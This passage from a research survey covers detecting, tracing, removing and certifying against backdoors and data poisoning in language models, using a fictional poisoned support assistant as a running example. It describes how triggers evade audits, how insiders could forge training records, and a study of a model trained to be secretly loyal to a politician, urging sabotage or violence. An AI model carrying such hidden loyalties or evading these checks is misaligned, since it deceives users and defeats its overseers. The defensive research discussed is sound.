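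The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models, though it gave different kinds of clues. In two of the models, the trigger was a fixed string of characters that made the model answer any harmful request. The rankings didn't reveal the string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives came near the top. An auditor would learn from this that someone had probably interfered with the model's refusals.

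Some of this success came from the choice of prompts. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few on subjects close to the triggers. They say a large collection of real prompts would be a cleaner test. The experiments also don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Some group will always rank first, even when both models were trained honestly, and that group can be about a sensitive subject.

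The choice of clean model matters too. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two poisoned Qwen models, the triggers still scored above average, but few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires another round of fine-tuning.

The network company has an advantage over most because it has the model it downloaded before fine-tuning. It would have to include ordinary support questions in the matching prompts so that the copy learned the harmless changes from fine-tuning. But if those questions mentioned the KR-408, the copy might also learn the backdoor, and comparing the models would no longer reveal it. The company could avoid this by dividing its catalogue in two, matching the models on questions about one half and comparing them on questions about the other, then swapping the halves.

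### Detecting a trigger and controlling the payload

Even a tester who can see a trigger's effect inside a model may fail to remove the backdoor by disabling whatever responds to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. When three particular Latin words follow an English prompt, the model continues in French. Another three words make it continue in German.

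The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They checked whether each feature was active on triggered prompts and inactive on other text, including ordinary requests for translation. They also checked whether the model's behaviour changed when they switched the feature off, or switched it on for a prompt without the trigger.

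In the 8-billion-parameter model, features at three places in the same layer detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Two of these places were the outputs of the layer's main components, and switching off the features there had little effect on the output language. The third was the residual stream, the running total of values that passes from layer to layer. Switching off selected features there cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of those features to ordinary English prompts made the model continue 89% of them in French.

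Switching off features in the residual stream cut the German backdoor's rate of German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature to English prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model saw little German in training. This result means that a tester can't dismiss a feature just because adding it has no effect.

All of these results depended on examples containing the trigger. To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text without it. Some of the features could change the language the model wrote in. Turning off features in a later layer cut French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. But the researchers still needed prompts containing the trigger to choose the features and measure the effect, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't simply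 repeat the procedure.

### Removing the backdoor

Deleting the parts of a model that carry a backdoor is risky if they also do useful work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's triggers with those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in either group, between 18% and 43% were in both. Disabling all the heads involved in the French backdoor could therefore harm the model's ordinary French.

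Pruning, which removes parts of a model, can badly damage its general abilities. In ToxScreen's experiments, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of the harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of component cut it to about 7%. The models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the backdoors that produced negative replies, pruning half of either type cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with similar damage to the models. Pruning 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that the backdoor had survived, although the judge may also have mistaken some badly damaged output for negativity.

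A defender who knows the payload can train the model against it, as Souly and colleagues did with German questions and English answers. Without that knowledge, further training can make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues recall that this happened in *Sleeper Agents* when the models were trained on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

Two newer proposals are meant to work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor, one they understand, and use it to remove the unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that rewards a poisoned model for identifying its own trigger, which the defender can then use against the backdoor. Any such method also requires a way to tell whether it has worked. Researchers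 who know the trigger can measure how often it works before and after, but a company that doesn't know it may see the same normal replies whether or not the backdoor is gone.

### What each task requires

The table shows what a tester needs for each method in addition to the weights.

| Method | Task | Clean model needed? | Payload needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Noticing | Yes, preferably from the same family | No |
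| Microsoft's scanner | Noticing and recovering | No | Partly, to design the final check |
| Token scan | Recovering | No, though one helps to show what is unusual | Yes |
| Curvature measure | Recovering | No | Yes |
| Switching off features | Removing | No | Yes, and the trigger too |
| Pruning | Removing | No | Yes, to check that it worked |

Noticing that a model has been poisoned is the most realistic of the three tasks. A tester may be able to do it with a suitable clean model, or without one if fine-tuning has left the suspect model unusually easy to manipulate. Recovering the trigger has worked well mainly for short, fixed phrases that the model has memorised or that a tester can put on a list. Removal is the least developed task, and without a reliable way to set off the payload, nobody can confirm that removal has worked.

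A high score for questions about the KR-408 would be enough for the network company to start an investigation. If it then found the fake tickets, it could go back to the model it downloaded instead of repairing the poisoned weights.

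## What checks on data, training and live use add

The network company has to find the fake tickets before it can retrain its assistant without them. The assistant's replies and weights don't show which tickets taught it to recommend the vendor. That evidence exists only in the data and in the records of who handled it. A company can also check a model during training and while customers are using it.

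### Fixing the contents of a dataset

A single hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed, but not what. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree, which can help show which examples changed. Software computes a hash for each example from its identifier, label and files. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing a single label changes the root. The company can publish the root in a log that nobody can rewrite, and the training software can recompute it before loading any data and stop if the two don't match. Proving that one example belongs to a set of 100,000 takes about 17 hashes.

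Like any hash, the tree reveals only changes made after it is built, so the company has to build it early. If the company had built one from its original ticket system and another after the clean-up, it could have compared the two lists of identifiers and found 250 tickets with no original. This comparison would fail only if the contractor had overwritten genuine tickets instead of adding new ones.

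Records also need to show what happened to individual examples. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that a tamper-proof log can still leave this out. An entry that reads only "100,000 tickets cleaned in March" would not help anyone trace the fake tickets.

An insider who controls the records can falsify them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that produces a signed inventory of a training run, with hashes that let an outsider check the dataset and the finished model. In the current prototype, the training platform signs everything with one key, so an employee with access to that key could produce a false inventory with a valid signature. If an outside body kept its own copy of each root, it would be harder for an insider to change the records later, but the insider could still enter false information at the start.

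### Rating the training examples

Web filters score whole pages, but a language model can read each training example and judge its content. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data they had used to make a model secretly loyal to a politician. The poison samples encouraged users to take extreme actions on the politician's behalf, such as sabotage or political violence. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of top-rated conversations that were poison.

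| Poison in the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poison samples | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The rater gave the top score to two harmless conversations in every dataset, so precision fell only because there was less poison to find. The counts are very small, though, and one out of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

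The attack hardly weakened as the poison became a smaller share of the data. When Lamerton and Roger kept the amount of poison about the same and added more ordinary conversations, the model still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it. A larger dataset can therefore make poison harder to find without making it much less effective.

If the rater read all 100,000 support tickets and made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 100 of the fake tickets and 2,100 genuine ones, so about one flagged ticket in 22 would be fake. A few employees could check those 2,200 tickets in about a week. But the rater would probably catch far fewer than 100 fakes, because a polite recommendation is much less alarming than a call for violence. Rating only a random sample of 100 tickets would be of little use, since 78% of such samples would contain no fakes.

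The company might do better to count how often each vendor appears, by product and by contractor. Each fake ticket looks normal on its own, but 250 from one contractor that all recommend the same vendor for the same product would stand out.

Some poison may escape every dataset-level check. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 such defences, and recommends adding white-box methods and audits of the trained model.

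### Checking what a training run used

Checking a dataset carefully does not protect against tickets that someone adds after the review. A record of the training run can link the finished model to the data that went into it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a signed record that lists the versions of the data and code, the training settings and the hash of the resulting model. Before anyone can use a model, a software gate checks its record, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. If the record is missing, the gate quarantines the model until someone supplies the evidence.

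The proposal includes a plan for testing it but no results yet. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor. In the support example, the assistant would pass the gate because the company did train it on the tickets listed in the record.

A signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance records, which can show which datasets a developer was allowed to use, from a proof of training, which can show which batches the developer actually used. In one early method, Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves copies of the model during the run, along with the data used between them. A verifier then repeats part of the run and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers found ways to forge these training logs with less work than honest training takes.

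*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a Proof-of-Training-Data, which is any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's methods uses the fact that a model temporarily fits an example unusually well just after training on it. This can confirm that the trainer used the declared data, but *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) argues that it is bad at detecting extra poison that the trainer didn't declare. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the approach also doesn't work when nobody fully knows the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning.

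Cryptographic proofs can cover every step without revealing the data, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Their own method checks only some of the steps. At each update, the software records a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after. Every record depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder records without breaking the chain. The software then repeats a random selection of updates to see whether the declared batch really produces the recorded result. If it repeats each update with probability p, the chance that k false updates all escape is:

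(1 − p)^k

If an employee adds 250 tickets to 250 different updates, and the software repeats 2% of all updates, the chance that it repeats none of the altered ones is 0.98^250, or about 0.6%. Someone who tampered with a single update would have a 98% chance of escaping this check. The fingerprints also make tampering harder, because a change that leaves them intact has to alter many weights.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A verifier can also use the method to check whether a particular example was in the training data, or to prove that it wasn't if they have access to the data. But in the practical version, part of the checking program runs on the trainer's computer, and the researchers have to assume that the trainer can't copy or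 alter that part, though a skilled insider would have a strong reason to try.

### Drills with marked samples

A developer can test its checks by planting harmless samples and counting how many get through. The network company, for example, could ask someone outside the data team to write 300 fake tickets that recommend an invented vendor for invented products. That person would keep a private list of the product codes and submit the tickets through the same routes as real data, including contractors' uploads. The data team would run its usual checks without knowing about the drill. Afterwards, someone would search the dataset for the codes, count the surviving tickets and delete them before training.

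If 60 of the 300 tickets got through, the checks would have missed 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%. The company could also count how many remained after each step to see which checks were useful. Graf and colleagues ran a similar test with planted comments.

The result applies only to samples like the ones in the drill. If all 300 tickets contained an obviously fake web address, a simple filter might catch every one and still miss the contractor's. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests a contest to address this in its note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). The defenders choose their data filters and audits, then stop changing them while an attacking team looks for poison that gets through. If the attackers fail, they get more advantages, such as the chance to practise against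 the defences or to see inside the model during training. Once they succeed, they stop changing their attack and the defenders try to improve.

This kind of contest also tests the audits that come after training, which a search for surviving tickets can't do. But the team has to train poisoned models, so a company would want to use small copies that it never releases.

### Training on separate partitions

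A developer can limit how much influence each training example has instead of looking for poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and can change only one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on which supplier to recommend, and 70 choose supplier A while 30 choose supplier B. Each poison sample could at worst switch one vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 switches, A still wins by 51 to 49, but one more makes it a tie. The answer is therefore certain to withstand k additions or removals if:

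votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

Here the gap is 40, so k is 19. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It applies to one question at a time, so a wide gap on a question about refunds does not protect the answer to a question that mentions KR-408. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one and adds another.

The contractor planted 250 tickets, so the company would need more than 500 models. Even if 500 models all agreed, the guarantee would cover at most 249 added tickets, and it would cover far fewer if they disagreed. The size of the guarantee also depends heavily on the task. In Levine and Feizi's tests, their method could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images when recognising handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small colour photographs.

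Running many models takes a lot of computation, and each one learns from less data. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) reduced the computation for image classifiers by making each model smaller. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but in one test the small models took eight times as long to classify 50,000 images.

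Voting is also harder with language models, because two models can give the same advice in different words and split the vote. They can vote on one token at a time instead, but then none can go on to the next token until all have voted. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, made this work for fine-tuning. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, so the copies could vote on which software tool to use for a request. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models choose another valid tool call.

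The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But a reply took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 copies at once would remove the delay but would require far more hardware.

In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 parts and poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any guarantee could cover. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every case, in one from 48.9% to 5.7%. The method may therefore give more protection in practice than it guarantees.

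Having separately trained copies of a model vote on each answer doesn't protect against poison from pretraining, because all the copies start from the same pretrained model. To extend the guarantee to pretraining data, a developer would have to pretrain every voter separately. If Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens were split 500 ways, each model would get about 12 billion. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters, far smaller than a modern assistant.

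### Checking each message and reply

Once a model is in use, testers no longer have to guess the trigger, because a customer or an attacker will supply it. A live check looks for signs that someone has just used the trigger.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for replies in which the model is unusually confident in every word. A model's confidence often drops at points in an ordinary sentence where several words would fit, but it stays high throughout a memorised payload. ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the reply if the model gives its chosen token a probability above 99% ten times in a row. It needs only these probabilities and adds almost no delay. In one test, it increased the average reply time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

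The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, using five kinds of trigger. The main payload was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught 94.1% to 99.8% of the replies that contained the payload, depending on the model and dataset. It also wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of ordinary inputs.

Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, which would be very unusual in real use. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the check catches 99% of those messages but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would raise 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

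Wang and colleagues also used favourable conditions, since 10% of the training examples were poisoned and all of those had the same payload. The support assistant's recommendations share little more than a vendor's name, which is probably shorter than ten tokens, so ConfGuard would be unlikely to detect them.

A study from August 2026 tests models that sort text into categories and give a short reason for each choice. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, check whether the reason has anything to do with the text. Suppose a customer writes that a router is smoking, and a hidden trigger makes the model label the message "not urgent". The model might explain that the customer has a general question, although nothing in the message says so. The score is:

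drift = 1 − the larger of word overlap and similarity to the closest clause

Word overlap is the share of meaningful words in the explanation that also appear in the message. Before using the check, the defender runs 256 clean messages through the model and sets each category's threshold so that it should flag about 5% of them.

Liu and Zou tested 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Without the check, the attacks worked at least 98.7% of the time. With the check, in 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggered messages escaped detection and got the attacker's label. In the worst case, 50% did. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%.

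The check did much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give believable explanations. Even with the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, it missed 69% to 92% of triggered messages. A more thorough version, which asks the model to quote its evidence and then judge the quotes separately, missed 46% to 63%. Liu and Zou therefore recommend using the checks to send suspicious messages to a person rather than to block them automatically.

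### Judging an input and judging a model

The same false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms in a live check, which runs on every message, than in a scanner that examines a model's weights. A scanner with a 5% rate will flag one clean model in 20, and a company can spend a few days investigating each one. If a live check has the same rate and the assistant gets 10,000 messages a day, staff will have to handle about 500 false alarms daily.

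A live check can't clear a model for release. If it raises no alarm for six months, that may be because nobody has used the trigger yet. The first triggered reply can do harm if the check misses it or if the software shows it to the customer before the check finishes.

On the other hand, a live check gets many chances to notice a backdoor that customers often trigger. If it caught only 20% of triggered messages, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one out of 20 such messages. One alarm would probably look like another mistake, but several alarms about the KR-408 would give staff a reason to search the tickets for that code.

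### Research priorities and public disclosure

Forethought's note proposes a set of research priorities that its author describes as rough. The author is most concerned about a future AI system that can do AI research at the level of a human expert and is secretly loyal to one person. It could pass that loyalty on to the models it helps build and eventually help that person seize power.

The note groups research by how well companies protect their models. Under Plan A, a company keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data, audits the trained model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B omits the data records, and Plan C includes only the audits. The author would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

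The author thinks Plan A is the best long-term solution, but argues that companies may have only Plan B in place if very capable AI arrives within a few years, and that the risk would be higher in that case. Plan C gets little because better machine-learning methods can't stop someone from swapping one model for another.

The note's author assumed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, which already looks doubtful. Lamerton and Roger's later audits mostly failed to do so, but their models were loyal only in narrow circumstances. A model that pursued its hidden goal all the time might be easier to catch.

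The priorities also depend on the kind of attack. Better data records are the obvious place for the network company to start, because it owns the tickets and can trace who edited them. A company that downloads a model pretrained on trillions of words from the web cannot trace the model's training data this way.

The author suspects that leading AI companies are still at Plan C, but this is an outsider's guess, and the Anthropic disclosures described earlier don't settle it. They show where poison might enter, but not how much of it Anthropic's checks would catch. Outside auditors rarely see the data, so they can't measure this themselves. A developer could give them something to assess without releasing its data by publishing how many marked samples it planted in a drill, what they looked like and how many reached the final training set.
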